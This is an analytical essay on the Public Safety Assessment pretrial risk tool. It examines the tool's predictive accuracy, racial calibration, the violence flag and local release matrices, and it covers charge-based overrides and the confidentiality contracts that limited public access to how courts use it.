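The increase in risk from one score to the next also varies. In Kentucky, 2 to 7 more people in 100 miss court with each extra point on the FTA scale. In Fulton County, people with a 3, a 4 and a 5 missed court at nearly the same rate, so a judge who treated a 5 as clearly worse than a 3 would be reacting to a difference of about three people in 100. Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen (2020), in *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL*, used 6,345 cases to test whether each step up a scale added the same risk. Each step on the NCA scale added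 roughly five percentage points, but steps on the FTA scale ranged from 3.2 to 12.9 percentage points. In Los Angeles, people with an NCA score of 6 had slightly fewer new arrests than people with a 5, although only 413 people had a 6.

### How well the scores rank people

Researchers usually sum up a tool's performance in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen released person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1.

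| Place | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Fulton County | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Los Angeles, complete records | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| McLean County | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

An AUC of 0.65 means that if you pair a defendant who had the predicted outcome with one who did not, the PSA ranks the two correctly about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The Kentucky researchers call this "good", using a scale for criminal justice tools that rates 0.55 to 0.63 as fair, 0.64 to 0.70 as good and anything higher as excellent. A county official who reads only the word "good" could easily think the PSA predicts better than it does.

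Other counties have had similar or weaker results. In Pierce County, Washington, APPR reports an AUC of 0.61 for new arrests and a lower one for missed court dates. In Kane County, Illinois, new arrests did not rise reliably between NCA scores of 4 and 5 or between 5 and 6. Several of these studies probably missed some arrests. Greiner and colleagues, for instance, asked for statewide arrest records but had not received them when they finished, so their data may omit arrests outside McLean County.

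The AUC measures only how well the scores rank people by risk. If every risk in a county doubled, the AUC could stay the same, which is how Los Angeles can have the best AUCs in the table and percentages far from those elsewhere. A judge can look at the AUC to see whether a 5 is riskier than a 2, but needs the local outcome rates to know how often people with a 5 miss court.

Most of the FTA score's ability to rank defendants may also come from just one of its four items, the number of recently missed court dates. In Kentucky, that number had a correlation of 0.17 with missing court again, and the full score had a correlation of 0.19. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) In McLean County, the number of recently missed dates correlated with missing court more strongly than the full score did.

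The NCA score adds two points for being 22 or younger, but in the Kentucky data youth had a correlation of 0.000 with new arrests. The points may still be justified, because young people have had less time to collect convictions. If they are arrested as often as older people with longer records, youth must add some risk of its own. A model that considers age and record together could show how much, which a simple correlation can't. The developers' coefficients might show this, but they are unpublished.

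### The violence flag

In every place with published figures, people with the violence flag had new violent arrests about three times as often as people without it. A flagged person's chance of a new violent arrest also depends on how rare such arrests are overall.

| Place | New violent arrests per 100 people with the flag | Per 100 people without it | Share of all cases with a new violent arrest that had the flag |
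|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 3 | 1 | 18% |
| Harris County, Texas | 10 | 4 | – |
| McLean County | 13 | 4 | – |
| Fulton County | 22 | 7 | 6% |
| Los Angeles | 30 | 8 | 8% |

In Kentucky, 97 of every 100 people with the flag had no new violent arrest. The flag also missed most of the cases that did lead to one. Of the 1,826 Kentucky cases with a new violent arrest, 1,501 involved someone without the flag (last column).

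Comparing places takes some care because researchers have used different cutoffs for the violence flag. The yes-or-no flag is based on a violence scale from 1 to 6 that the judge normally doesn't see. The published rule flags people with four or more points, which corresponds to a 5 or a 6 on that scale. The Kentucky team used this rule, and the Fulton figures above apply it to the county's published counts, which show 86 violent arrests among 399 people. Hess and Turner also flagged people with a 4 on the scale. If their scale follows the usual conversion, the published rule would have flagged 663 people in Los Angeles instead of 1,431, and 242 of those 663, or 37 per cent, had a new violent arrest.

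Turning the scale into a flag also loses information. In Los Angeles the full violence scale had an AUC of 0.67, but the flag had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. Studies often report the AUC of the full violence scale, which can make the tool look more predictive than the flag the judge sees.

### Whether a score means the same for Black and white people

A tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcome rate, whichever group they belong to. The Kentucky researchers found that the PSA mostly met this standard, except at the low end of the FTA scale. Among people who scored 1, about 11 in 100 Black people and 7 in 100 white people missed court. The gap was smaller at 2, and there was no reliable gap from 3 upwards. Greiner and colleagues found the same pattern in McLean County, and APPR reports a similar one in Lucas County, Ohio. The lowest FTA scores therefore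 understate how often Black defendants miss court, which, if anything, works in their favour at the hearing.

New arrests in Kentucky differed slightly in the other direction. At NCA scores of 2 and 3, white people had more new arrests than Black people with the same score. Black people had higher rates of arrest for violent crimes at the four lowest levels of the violence scale. In Fulton County, the researchers found no significant differences at any score, but they compared white people with everyone else combined.

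In Kentucky, the FTA score ranked Black defendants by their risk of missing court less accurately than it ranked white defendants, even where its percentages were right. Its AUC was 0.61 for Black defendants and 0.66 for white defendants.

Calibration is also measured against the records as they stand. The Fulton County researchers point out that an arrest reflects the actions of police as well as those of the person arrested. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool can still count as calibrated by predicting those arrests correctly for both groups.

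A calibrated tool can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose that in both group A and group B, 40 of every 100 people with a high score miss court, and 10 of every 100 with a low score do. Suppose also that half of group A has a high score, compared with a fifth of group B.

| Invented data, 100 people in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, missed court | 20 | 8 |
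| High score, attended | 30 | 12 |
| Low score, missed court | 5 | 8 |
| Low score, attended | 45 | 72 |
| Share of those who attended that had a high score | 40% | 14% |

A person in group A who would have attended every hearing is nearly three times as likely to have a high score as a similar person in group B. Faddoul and colleagues raise this objection to the PSA, citing a 2016 proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that no imperfect tool can equalise both calibration and error rates across groups when base rates differ. APPR reports that wrongly high scores were more common among Black people in Lucas County. Faddoul and colleagues want the foundation to state which kind of fairness it chose and why, which seems reasonable because a court can't learn this from the weights.

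### Would releasing everyone be more accurate?

In the Kentucky data, 14.8 per cent of released people missed court. Faddoul and colleagues argue that a rule recommending release for everyone would therefore be right about 85 per cent of the time and would "vastly" outperform the PSA, whose accuracy they put at about 64 per cent.

The 85 per cent figure is accuracy, the share of all predictions that turn out right, whereas the 64 per cent figure is an AUC. The release-everyone rule has an AUC of 0.5 because it gives everyone the same prediction and so can't rank one person above another.

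To compare the PSA fairly with releasing everyone, we need its accuracy, which depends on the score at which it is taken to predict a missed hearing. By a rough calculation from the Kentucky counts, the PSA is right about 84 per cent of the time if only a 6 is taken as that prediction, and about 79 per cent if a 5 or a 6 is. Releasing everyone is therefore more accurate, but by less than the 21 points that Faddoul and colleagues imply.

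In Kentucky, predicting that everyone will attend court produces fewer errors than predicting that people with high FTA scores will miss it, because the missed-court rate is not above one half at any score. Greiner and colleagues describe the same problem in McLean County, where at least 80 per cent of people avoided each bad outcome. Instead of plain accuracy, they rely on a measure that averages the share of correct predictions among people who had the outcome with the share among people who didn't. Predicting that everyone will attend gets 50 per cent on this measure, while the FTA score got 67 per cent at its best cutoff.

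Even judged by accuracy alone, the argument for releasing everyone instead of using the score fails in Los Angeles. Releasing everyone would be right for only 46 per cent of the complete records, because defendants missed court in the other 54 per cent. Treating scores of 3 and above as predictions of a missed hearing would be right for 68 per cent. Hess and Turner note, however, that the violence flag is 90 per cent accurate, while a rule that flagged nobody would be 91 per cent accurate.

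Accuracy also gives equal weight to jailing someone who would have come to court and releasing someone who doesn't. Few people weigh these mistakes equally for every outcome. If a court detained 100 people with Kentucky's violence flag, it would prevent about three violent arrests and hold 97 people who would have had none. To justify that, the court would have to regard one violent arrest as at least 32 times as bad as one needless detention. For people with an FTA score of 5, detention would needlessly jail about three people for each missed hearing it prevented. Statistics can't determine whether either trade is acceptable, but a judge needs these numbers to consider it.

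The evidence supports Faddoul and colleagues on this point. A high score sounds like a prediction that something bad will happen, but in Kentucky each of the three outcomes usually doesn't happen, whatever the score. They acknowledge that the data cover only people whom judges released, but reply that even if the true rate of violent arrest among flagged people were 6 per cent instead of 3, nearly all of those people would still be detained needlessly.

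The ranking can still be useful when base rates are low, because a court can do things other than detain. Suppose a county can phone 100 people the day before a hearing. Going by the Kentucky rates, it would probably reach 32 people who would otherwise miss court if it called those with an FTA score of 6, and eight if it called those with a score of 1. If a prediction is wrong, someone gets an unnecessary phone call.

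The studies also define "false positive rate" differently. Faddoul and colleagues use it for the share of flagged people who have no violent arrest, which is 97 per cent in Kentucky. Hess and Turner call that the false discovery rate and use "false positive rate" for the share of people without a violent arrest who were flagged. In Los Angeles, the false discovery rate is about 70 per cent and the false positive rate, as Hess and Turner define it, is 2 per cent. Both figures are correct for the same flag, so advocates on either side can quote one that sounds decisive.

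### The Handoff Tree

Faddoul and colleagues propose an alternative called the Handoff Tree. It gives an error rate with every prediction, and it makes no prediction when past cases don't clearly favor one outcome.

The tree sorts people by their answers to a series of questions, such as whether they are over 33 and how many court dates they have missed. Each set of answers leads to a cluster of past defendants who gave the same answers. The tool never recommends release or detention. If nearly everyone in the cluster came to court, it reports "very low risk" and the share who didn't. If enough of them missed court, it reports "high risk" and the share who attended. For clusters in between, the decision is left to the judge, who can ask why the person missed an earlier hearing and whether a reminder or a bus ticket would solve the problem.

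The worked example uses two facts, age and missed court dates, with illustrative data. People between 33 and 60 with no missed dates almost always attend, so the tool makes a prediction. People under 33 with one missed date are a mixed group, so the judge decides. The tool labels people with four or more missed dates "high risk" and prints an error rate of 60 per cent beside the label.

If 60 per cent of that last cluster's members attend, the past cases are close to evenly split, and by the tree's own logic the tool should hand the decision over. Faddoul and colleagues avoid this by setting separate thresholds for high and low risk, and they say that choosing them is a political decision. Somebody still has to decide how many people who would have attended may be labelled "high risk", and the PSA's critics want that same choice explained.

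Kentucky's figures suggest how such a tool might work. If "very low risk" required that fewer than 13 in 100 people miss court, FTA scores of 1 and 2 would qualify. The share who miss court would not come near a majority at any score. The tool would then identify the easy cases and leave the hard ones to the judge, who would have less statistical help with them than the PSA gives now. Some people would consider that an improvement, since the judge could look into the person's circumstances. Others would point out that judges made those decisions unaided before, and that the PSA was built partly because people were dissatisfied with the results.

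The idea also confuses two kinds of uncertainty. A researcher with records on 5,000 people can be quite sure that about a third of them missed court but not know which third. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the proportion, but not about which people missed court. Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that their design would not predict much better than the PSA, because the outcomes are inherently hard to predict.

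A county could adopt the most useful part of the proposal without the tree, by printing a line on the existing PSA report stating that, of every 100 local people with this score, 20 missed court and 80 did not. The county would only need to validate the score locally and be willing to update the figures.

### Untrained people and other formulas

If the PSA ranks people only moderately well, a person without a formula might do as well. The best-known test of this concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose full formula is secret. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people with no legal training to read short descriptions of defendants and guess who would reoffend. Faddoul and colleagues report that the participants' median accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for COMPAS. About 46 per cent of the defendants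 reoffended, so always guessing "no" would have been right about 54 per cent of the time, which makes accuracy a fairer measure here than in Kentucky.

Zhiyuan Lin, Jennifer Skeem and colleagues replied in 2020 that the conditions had favoured the human participants, who learned after each guess whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback. According to Wang and colleagues, the later work showed that algorithms beat people in three datasets, by an especially wide margin when there were many risk factors. Neither experiment tested the PSA or used judges at real hearings. Together they suggest that a person given a few plain facts and regular feedback can match a formula, and that the formula's advantage grows when the feedback stops or there are more risk factors.

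Critics such as Faddoul and colleagues suspect that the PSA's simplicity makes it less accurate. Wang and colleagues, whose work Arnold Ventures partly funded, tested this on about 250,000 Kentucky records. They compared the PSA with complex machine-learning models that no person can follow step by step, and with several kinds of model that a person can read. They tested how well each predicted a new charge that led to a conviction within six months or two years, although the PSA is meant to predict a new arrest before trial.

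The best readable models came within 1.5 percentage points of the best complex model's AUC on every outcome, and usually within one. So a court would gain very little by adopting a model that nobody can read. Nearly all the readable models also beat the PSA. Some of that advantage may come from local training, since the new models used only Kentucky records. When Wang and colleagues trained standard models for general reoffending in Kentucky and tested them in Broward County, Florida, the AUC fell by 3.5 to 6 points. When they trained the models in Broward and tested them in Kentucky, it fell by 5.1 to 8.6 points.

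The one readable model that did not beat the PSA is instructive. Wang and colleagues used a program that searches for the best whole-number points directly, instead of rounding a model's output afterwards as the PSA's developers did. For a new conviction within two years in Kentucky, it produced a table with three lines: one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three, and another for at least five. The total converts to a probability by the formula

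probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points))

which gives 12, 27, 50 and 73 per cent for totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The PSA's NCA total, with its seven facts and 13 possible points, had an AUC only 0.3 percentage points higher. A count of prior arrests therefore ranked people almost as well as the PSA did on this outcome, and it came with a stated probability that a court could check. Although its lines refer to arrests, Wang and colleagues built their Kentucky data from charges that led to a conviction, as most of the PSA's record items do.

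*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015), an earlier paper from the same research group, offers an explanation for such near-ties. It reports that a range of methods were about equally accurate across many problems of predicting reoffending, and infers that a large number of different models must perform about equally well. Two models with similar overall accuracy can still give the same person different scores.

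The PSA's NCA score counts convictions and sentences from a person's whole adult life. In a 2023 study that APPR lists among its research, DeMichele, Inkpen and colleagues rescored people from a large jurisdiction using only their most recent criminal history, with cutoffs ranging from one to ten years. The shorter histories predicted new arrests as well as the full ones did, and they put a smaller share of Black people in the high-risk group.

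## From score to recommendation

Courts convert the scores into a recommendation with a second algorithm, the matrix. It is a grid with the failure-to-appear (FTA) score on one side and the new-criminal-activity (NCA) score on the other. Each cell contains a release level, such as release with a monthly phone call. Staff find the cell where a person's two scores meet. In many places they then move the person up a level, or straight to the highest one, because of the current charge or the violence flag.

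These steps are as easy to follow as the scoring. But the developers derived the PSA's weights from case records, while a local committee picks the level in each cell.

### One person in two grids

New Orleans launched the PSA in July 2018, according to the City of New Orleans' *Criminal Justice Resources* page. The grid in the city's undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* has five levels. At Level 1, a released person gets only text reminders of court dates. At Level 4, they also have two meetings and two phone calls a month with staff, who check monthly for new arrests. Level 5 is a recommendation to hold a detention hearing. The violence flag adds one level.

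The 22-year-old from the earlier example has an FTA score of 4, an NCA score of 5 and no flag. In New Orleans, that leads to Level 4.

New Jersey staff follow the 12 steps in New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), and reach the grid at step 9. If the charge isn't on any of the state's special lists, the 22-year-old gets monitoring level 3, with a meeting and a phone call every other week. The two places would treat this person almost identically, but with small changes to the record, their treatment would differ.

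| Person | Scores | New Orleans | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 22-year-old | FTA 4, NCA 5 | Release, two meetings and two calls a month | Release, a meeting and a call every other week |
| The same person, arrested at 23 | FTA 4, NCA 4 | No change | Release, one meeting and one call a month |
| The 22-year-old with a second recent missed court date | FTA 5, NCA 5 | Detention hearing | Release with electronic monitoring or home detention |
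| A 20-year-old with one misdemeanour conviction, arrested on a violent charge | FTA 2, NCA 3, flag | Release, one meeting and one call a month | No release recommended |

The 23rd birthday makes no difference in New Orleans, but in New Jersey it roughly halves the supervision. The 20-year-old gets a recommendation of release in one place and detention in the other, because New Jersey treats a flag combined with a violent charge as grounds for recommending against release. (The last two New Jersey results assume a charge serious enough for state law to allow detention. Otherwise the final step lowers them to monitoring level 3.)

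Both grids leave 11 of their 36 cells blank because the PSA's scoring rules make those combinations impossible. The other 25 cells reflect policy choices. Someone with an FTA score of 1 has no pending charge, no conviction and no missed court date. Only youth can then add NCA points, so the NCA score can't be higher than 2, and the other four cells in that row are impossible. An FTA score of 6 requires a pending charge, a conviction and at least two recent missed court dates, which together bring the NCA score to at least 4.

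### Who fills in the other cells

APPR advises each jurisdiction to set up a policy team to design its release conditions matrix. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* lists the usual members as judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, victim services and the staff who run courts, jails and pretrial supervision. The team decides everything from the colours of the grid to the release level in each cell, though a few members may prepare a first draft from APPR's templates. The level in each cell should be what local officials "typically want" for people with those scores.

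The team makes its first choices without local data. APPR warns that a jurisdiction won't know its own outcome rates until it has used the PSA for a while, and suggests looking at the rates from the tool's development in the meantime. It expects later versions to be "less subjective".

Better rates would help the committee fill in the grid, but they would not be enough. Suppose a county learns that 20 of every 100 people with an FTA score of 4 miss court. The committee still has to decide whether that risk justifies two meetings a month, which take staff time and may make the released person miss a shift at work. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) write in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* that the cells usually reflect local policy goals, the requirements of state law and the resources available. A county with three supervision officers and a county with 30 could sensibly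 choose different levels of supervision for the same risk.

The committee also needs to know whether supervision works, which the PSA's scores can't show. APPR's guide reports that court reminders improve attendance by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, but it describes the evidence on monitoring as mixed. Two studies found that monitoring helped people at moderate or higher risk come to court, but research has generally failed to find that it reduces arrests, and one study found a benefit only after 180 days. Yet New Jersey's grid recommends more monitoring for people with a higher risk of arrest. If a person with an FTA score of 4 has an NCA score of 5 instead of 3, the grid recommends a meeting and a call every other week instead of one phone call a month.

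The two grids also differ in how much the FTA score matters. When the NCA score is 3, 4 or 5, New Jersey treats FTA scores of 2, 3 and 4 alike. When the NCA score is 3 or 4, New Orleans supervises a person with an FTA score of 4 more closely than a person with an FTA score of 3. Either choice could be reasonable, but neither grid comes with an explanation.

A committee's choice can also affect other decisions. In 2017 New Jersey's attorney general told police to presume in favour of a complaint-warrant, which means jail until a first hearing, for anyone who scored 3 or more on either scale. The threshold had been 4, and lowering it meant jailing more people before anyone consulted the courts' grid. *Directive 2016-6 v2.0* nevertheless justified the change by pointing to that grid, because officials had chosen to recommend monitoring from a score of 3.

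### When the charge overrides the scores

San Francisco's version had four steps, which Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) describe in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*. Staff first calculated the scores. In step two, they checked the booking charge against a list that included murder, robbery, carjacking, felony domestic violence and escape. A listed charge, extradition, or a violent charge combined with the violence flag led directly to "Release Not Recommended", whatever the scores. Everyone else went on to the grid in step three. In step four, staff raised the result by one level for charges such as arson or misdemeanour stalking, or for a violence flag without a violent charge.

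Faddoul and colleagues object to these "step-two exclusions". Counties could add their own, often based on intuition and social preference, although a risk tool is meant to test intuition against evidence. They point out that a person who kills a spouse may pose little danger to anyone else. They argue that the developers should measure the effect of charges and include it in the formula if charges do predict risk, and that judges don't need software to read the charge sheet if they don't. Lum and colleagues add that judges may mistake the override for a measurement and conclude that people booked on these charges are statistically more dangerous.

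There is a reasonable case for considering the charge somewhere, because the PSA estimates how likely an arrest is, not how much harm the next offence would do. Someone with no record gets low scores even when accused of something terrible. That person can't get the violence flag either, because it requires 4 points and a current violent charge adds at most 3.

In one such case in New Orleans in 2019, two men wounded in a gun battle with police had both been rated Level 1 (Perlstein, 2019). A local critic called the ratings "a travesty", but the magistrate commissioner ignored them and set bail at more than $1 million for each man. This supports Faddoul and colleagues' view that a judge who thinks a charge is serious enough can act on it without a built-in rule.

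New Jersey adopted a rule that recommends against release in many gun cases regardless of the PSA scores. The New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2017) had asked the courts for this change in April 2017. It gave the example of a man found with a loaded handgun who scored 1 on both scales. A judge released him, as the grid recommended. Prosecutors had not asked for detention in that case, and the office blamed the low scores for making detention hard to obtain. The office said it wanted to make it "more likely judges would impose detention".

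The state's Supreme Court agreed to much of this within weeks. New Jersey Courts announced in *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* that the recommendation would now be "no release" for 13 weapons offences and stricter monitoring for eight others. It would also be "no release" for people arrested while charges from two earlier releases were pending. The courts cited empirical data, concerns from the criminal justice community and an analysis by the Arnold Foundation, but the announcement contained no figures.

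Later changes had even less to do with prediction. A 2022 law required staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges, according to New Jersey Courts (2022). In October 2024, the legislature created the offence of home invasion burglary. About five weeks later it was on the no-release list, before anyone could have measured how people charged with it behaved on release. The accompanying order from the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) refers to the new law, not to any finding about the people it covers.

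These may all be defensible policies, and elected legislators are entitled to treat gun crime severely. The problem is that the judge receives the result as part of a risk assessment.

In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered a case of this kind. A 23-year-old with no convictions, pending charges or missed court dates scored 1 on both scales, but his first-degree robbery charge led to a recommendation against release. The trial judge listed the recommendation among several reasons for detaining him. The Supreme Court ruled that a recommendation based only on the charge can't justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. A concurring justice noted a "seeming incongruity" between the framework and the state's bail law, which presumes release for most charges. The man later pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery,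 which was not on the list of automatic exclusions.

### Charges that never led to a conviction

Police choose the booking charge, and prosecutors may drop or reduce it later. San Francisco staff had to use the booking charge because they produced the PSA report within 24 hours of booking, while prosecutors took about 48 hours to decide what to file. Lum and colleagues tested how much relying on the booking charge mattered. Boudin, a co-author, worked for the city's public defender's office, which represented the people in the study and supplied the reports.

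The public defender's office had saved 2,450 PSA reports from a pilot between mid-2016 and mid-2017. The researchers typed them into a spreadsheet, removed duplicates and incomplete files, and matched the rest to court records. They were left with 1,916. (The exclusions they list would leave 1,936.)

They then wrote code to reproduce San Francisco's rules, and its final recommendations matched those in the original reports 97.4 per cent of the time. Nearly all the mismatches came from the cell for an FTA score of 5 and an NCA score of 4, which contained two possible results. Staff had apparently interpreted the instructions for choosing between them differently, so people with the same scores could get different recommendations in the same city.

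Finally, the researchers ran the code twice for every case in which all charges had been settled, 88.3 per cent of the total. The first run used the booking charges, and the second used only charges from that arrest that ended in a conviction.

| Result | Using booking charges | Using conviction charges |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic "Release Not Recommended" | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Charge or flag raises the result one level | 23.7% | 9.1% |
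| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Average recommendation, from 1 (least strict) to 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

In 27.4 per cent of cases, the booking charges produced a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges would have. The FTA and NCA scores do not depend on the current charge, so the difference came entirely from the exclusions, the one-level increases and the flag. In a county that used only the two scores and the grid, both sets of charges would have produced the same recommendation.

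Black people were more likely than others to get an exclusion because of a charge that didn't hold up (24.5 per cent against 18.1 per cent), but their final recommendations rose about as often (27.2 per cent against 27.5 per cent). Lum and colleagues explain that more Black people were already at or near the top of the grid before staff considered the charge, which left less room for an increase. Under a grid more lenient than San Francisco's, such charges could therefore raise recommendations more often for Black people than for others.

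A conviction is an imperfect measure of what someone did. Prosecutors drop some well-founded charges, often because the person pleads guilty in another case. When the researchers removed cases with such pleas, the effect shrank but the pattern remained. An inflated booking charge can also create bias in the other direction, by influencing the plea bargain and ending up as a conviction. The study covers only one office's clients and doesn't show what judges did with the recommendations. I would treat 27 per cent as an estimate for one city's rules, not as an error rate for the PSA.

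### What the judge sees

The Montana Court Administrator's Office's *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2026) is a sample report about a page long. It lists the charges (trespass and theft), the scores (FTA 2, NCA 3, no flag) and the answer for each of the nine facts. The only entry under "Presumptive Release Conditions" is "Pretrial Monitoring Level 1, Passive". The notes give the chance of success for each score, such as a 90 per cent chance of appearing in court.

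The percentages are an improvement on a bare score, though the report doesn't give their source. The scores are correct, and a reader can check them using the nine answers. But the report doesn't explain why a 90 per cent chance of attendance and a 75 per cent chance of avoiding arrest lead to Level 1 instead of no monitoring. San Francisco's grid placed the same two scores at its lowest level, with court reminders and no active supervision.

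San Francisco's reports included the grid, so a judge could see how the scores led to the recommendation. They also showed whether an exclusion or a one-level increase had applied. Faddoul and colleagues found no justification for the grid, and they think this lack of justification encourages people to overrate what the algorithm can do.

New Orleans judges have a separate reference card, the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024). It describes the matrix as developed "for and by" the court's judicial officers and local stakeholders. It explains what the PSA predicts and whom staff assess, but not the cut-offs. Other courts have to design their own reports, and the Center for Effective Public Policy's *Smart Justice* (2025), a set of training slides for Californian counties, lists agreeing on a standard template as a common difficulty.

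### APPR's advice against the older frameworks

The first courts to use the PSA had a Decision Making Framework, which combined scores and charges and could recommend detention. According to a 2016 committee report from New Jersey Courts, Marie VanNostrand, one of the PSA's developers, created that state's version while working for the foundation. Its strictest recommendation was originally against release or, if the defendant was released, for maximum conditions. Some judges could read these as equal options. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2017) explained that detention was meant to be the preferred option, and the courts had by then reworded the recommendation to "No Release Recommended".

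When the foundation opened the PSA to all courts in 2018, it replaced the framework with a Release Conditions Matrix. In 2021, APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urged the early users to switch.

| Feature | Older practice | APPR's advice | Example of continued use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | Some cells recommend it | Leave it out of the matrix | New Jersey, 2024 |
| Serious charges | Automatic exclusions and increases | No automatic changes; the judge considers each case | New Jersey, 2024 |
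| Money bail | Some grids recommend it | Leave it out of the matrix | – |
| Colours | Red and orange for high scores | Avoid both | New Jersey, 2024 |

APPR's page *Promoting Success* states that the matrix "should never include detention", mainly because detention legally requires its own hearing. APPR therefore wants judges to decide on release first and then use the matrix to choose conditions. It also argues that most people succeed on release, even with high scores, and that automatic increases for serious charges undermine the research behind the tool. APPR, which promotes the tool, now largely agrees with Faddoul and colleagues about these increases.

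The detailed advice is less strict. APPR's guide to the matrix still lets a committee suggest that judges consider a higher level for certain violent charges, whatever the scores. A judge must now make the decision, but this change would matter little if judges followed the suggestion every time. APPR also asks courts to treat the levels as "presumptive" conditions and not as recommendations, but people still use the word "recommendation" in practice. For example, a 2026 report on New Orleans, the Safety and Justice Challenge's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Disparities From Arrest to Sentencing*, describes staff as using the PSA to make release recommendations.

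Courts don't have to follow the advice. In Davis County, Utah, the Utah State Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* uses the new name but keeps "Step-Up" and "Maximum" offences that raise the level of supervision. New Jersey's courts cannot follow the advice in full because the 2022 law requires some of the charge-based recommendations.

Removing detention from the grid also makes the role of the scores less transparent. APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* allows judges to consider PSA scores when they decide whether to detain someone, as long as the scores don't determine the result. In New Jersey, a defendant can look up the rule that a 6 on either scale normally leads to a recommendation against release. In a county that follows APPR, a 6 can still count towards detention, but no published rule shows how much, so the defendant gets an individual decision without a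 standard to argue against.

### Is a published grid more open than a judge's reasoning?

Defenders of the matrix can argue that bail decisions unavoidably involve value choices, and that a grid at least puts them in writing. Before the PSA, one judge might have detained people whom another judge in the same courthouse would have released, and nobody could have looked up either judge's threshold. With a grid, people can compare it with another county's, as in the table above, and ask local officials to change it.

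New Jersey provides good evidence for this argument. After the 2018 ruling, people could ask to reopen their detention hearings if the judge had relied solely on a charge-based recommendation. New Jersey Courts told them to consult the published framework to see whether the charge alone had produced their recommendation. They could not have checked a judge's unwritten rule of thumb this way. The attorney general's campaign for stricter gun rules also left a record, including a letter copied to the public defender and the American Civil Liberties Union.

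New Orleans, Davis County and Montana publish their rules, but the documents described above don't explain the individual levels. New Jersey gave brief reasons for its 2017 changes and a statutory basis for later ones, but its framework doesn't justify the original cells. APPR's guide covers how committees choose the layout, the levels and the conditions, but it has no step for writing down why they chose each level. APPR wants community members involved, yet everyone on the guide's list of critical participants comes from a criminal justice agency.

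Under New Jersey law, a judge who departs from a recommendation must give reasons, which a higher court can review. The grid comes with no such reasons for a defence lawyer to challenge. A lawyer can still argue that a client is an exception to a rule, but can't easily argue that the rule is wrong without knowing its purpose.

The missing reasons also make the grid harder to improve. APPR tells committees to revisit their levels once they have local outcome rates. Suppose New Orleans found that people at Level 4 were coming to court more often than expected. If the original committee chose two meetings a month because it feared missed hearings, the finding would be a reason to cut the meetings. If it chose them because it was worried about new arrests or had the staff available, the finding would not settle whether to cut them. The new committee would have to guess the original reason.

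## Secrecy by contract and disclosure by law

A defence lawyer who wants the reasons behind a grid, or the statistics behind the weights, can ask the court for its records. In the PSA's early years, the foundation's contracts often blocked such requests because courts had promised not to discuss the tool. Those contracts matter much less now, but a request for the statistics can still fail because the court never had the files.

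### Forty-two requests

For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Brauneis and Goodman filed 42 public-records requests in 23 states about six prediction programs, including requests to sixteen courts about the PSA. In almost every case, they found that the records did not show what policy judgements the program contained or allow a citizen to judge its usefulness and fairness.

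Many governments replied that they had no relevant records, according to the Benton Institute's *When the Government Rules by Software, Citizens are Left in the Dark*, a digest of a news article on the project. Others said that contracts prevented them from releasing some or all of their records. The first reply may be more worrying because, if it was accurate, those agencies had not documented how they chose or used the tools, so they had no such records for a disclosure law to make public.

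The foundation used the same confidentiality clause with different courts. San Francisco's Superior Court, which began using the PSA in 2016, had agreed not to disclose any information about the tool, including its "development, operation and presentation". Read literally, the clause covered far more than the formula, and a court official would have risked a breach by explaining how staff prepared a report or by passing on a training handout.

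A court in Florida released material, and Volusia County's training slides, which give outcome rates for each FTA score, are now public. Those rates are more useful to a defence lawyer than any computer code would be. Brauneis and Goodman make a similar point about all six programs. They found that agencies claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but that trade secrets were not the biggest obstacle, because a reader seldom needs the code to understand a predictive model. The reader needs a record of what the program was for, how its developers built it and how well it worked.

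The foundation's main argument for controlling the PSA today is that its "integrity" depends on uniform use. This is a good reason to stop a county from changing the points for a pending charge, since a score of 5 would then mean something different there, but not to stop it from telling people what the points are.

### Whether the clause still binds any court

The foundation published the points in 2016, the year San Francisco started using the tool. From then on, the wording of the court's contract barred the court from repeating figures that anyone could read in the foundation's public sheet.

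TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark*, which carries more of the same news article, reports that the foundation no longer required confidentiality and was happy to amend its existing agreements. A representative of the San Francisco court said its contract had not been updated. Goodman said, "You can really see who held the pen in the contracting process". By then, though, the court apparently only had to ask for the change.

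Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, wrote that the foundation still made courts sign an agreement not to treat the tool as an ordinary public record. For that term she cites Brauneis and Goodman and a journalism project. She also had a copy of a June 2018 agreement with Santa Clara County, California, but she cites it to show that the foundation kept all rights in the tool, including any trade secrets, and claimed no property in the county's data. Her footnotes therefore don't establish that new agreements still contained the confidentiality term in 2018.

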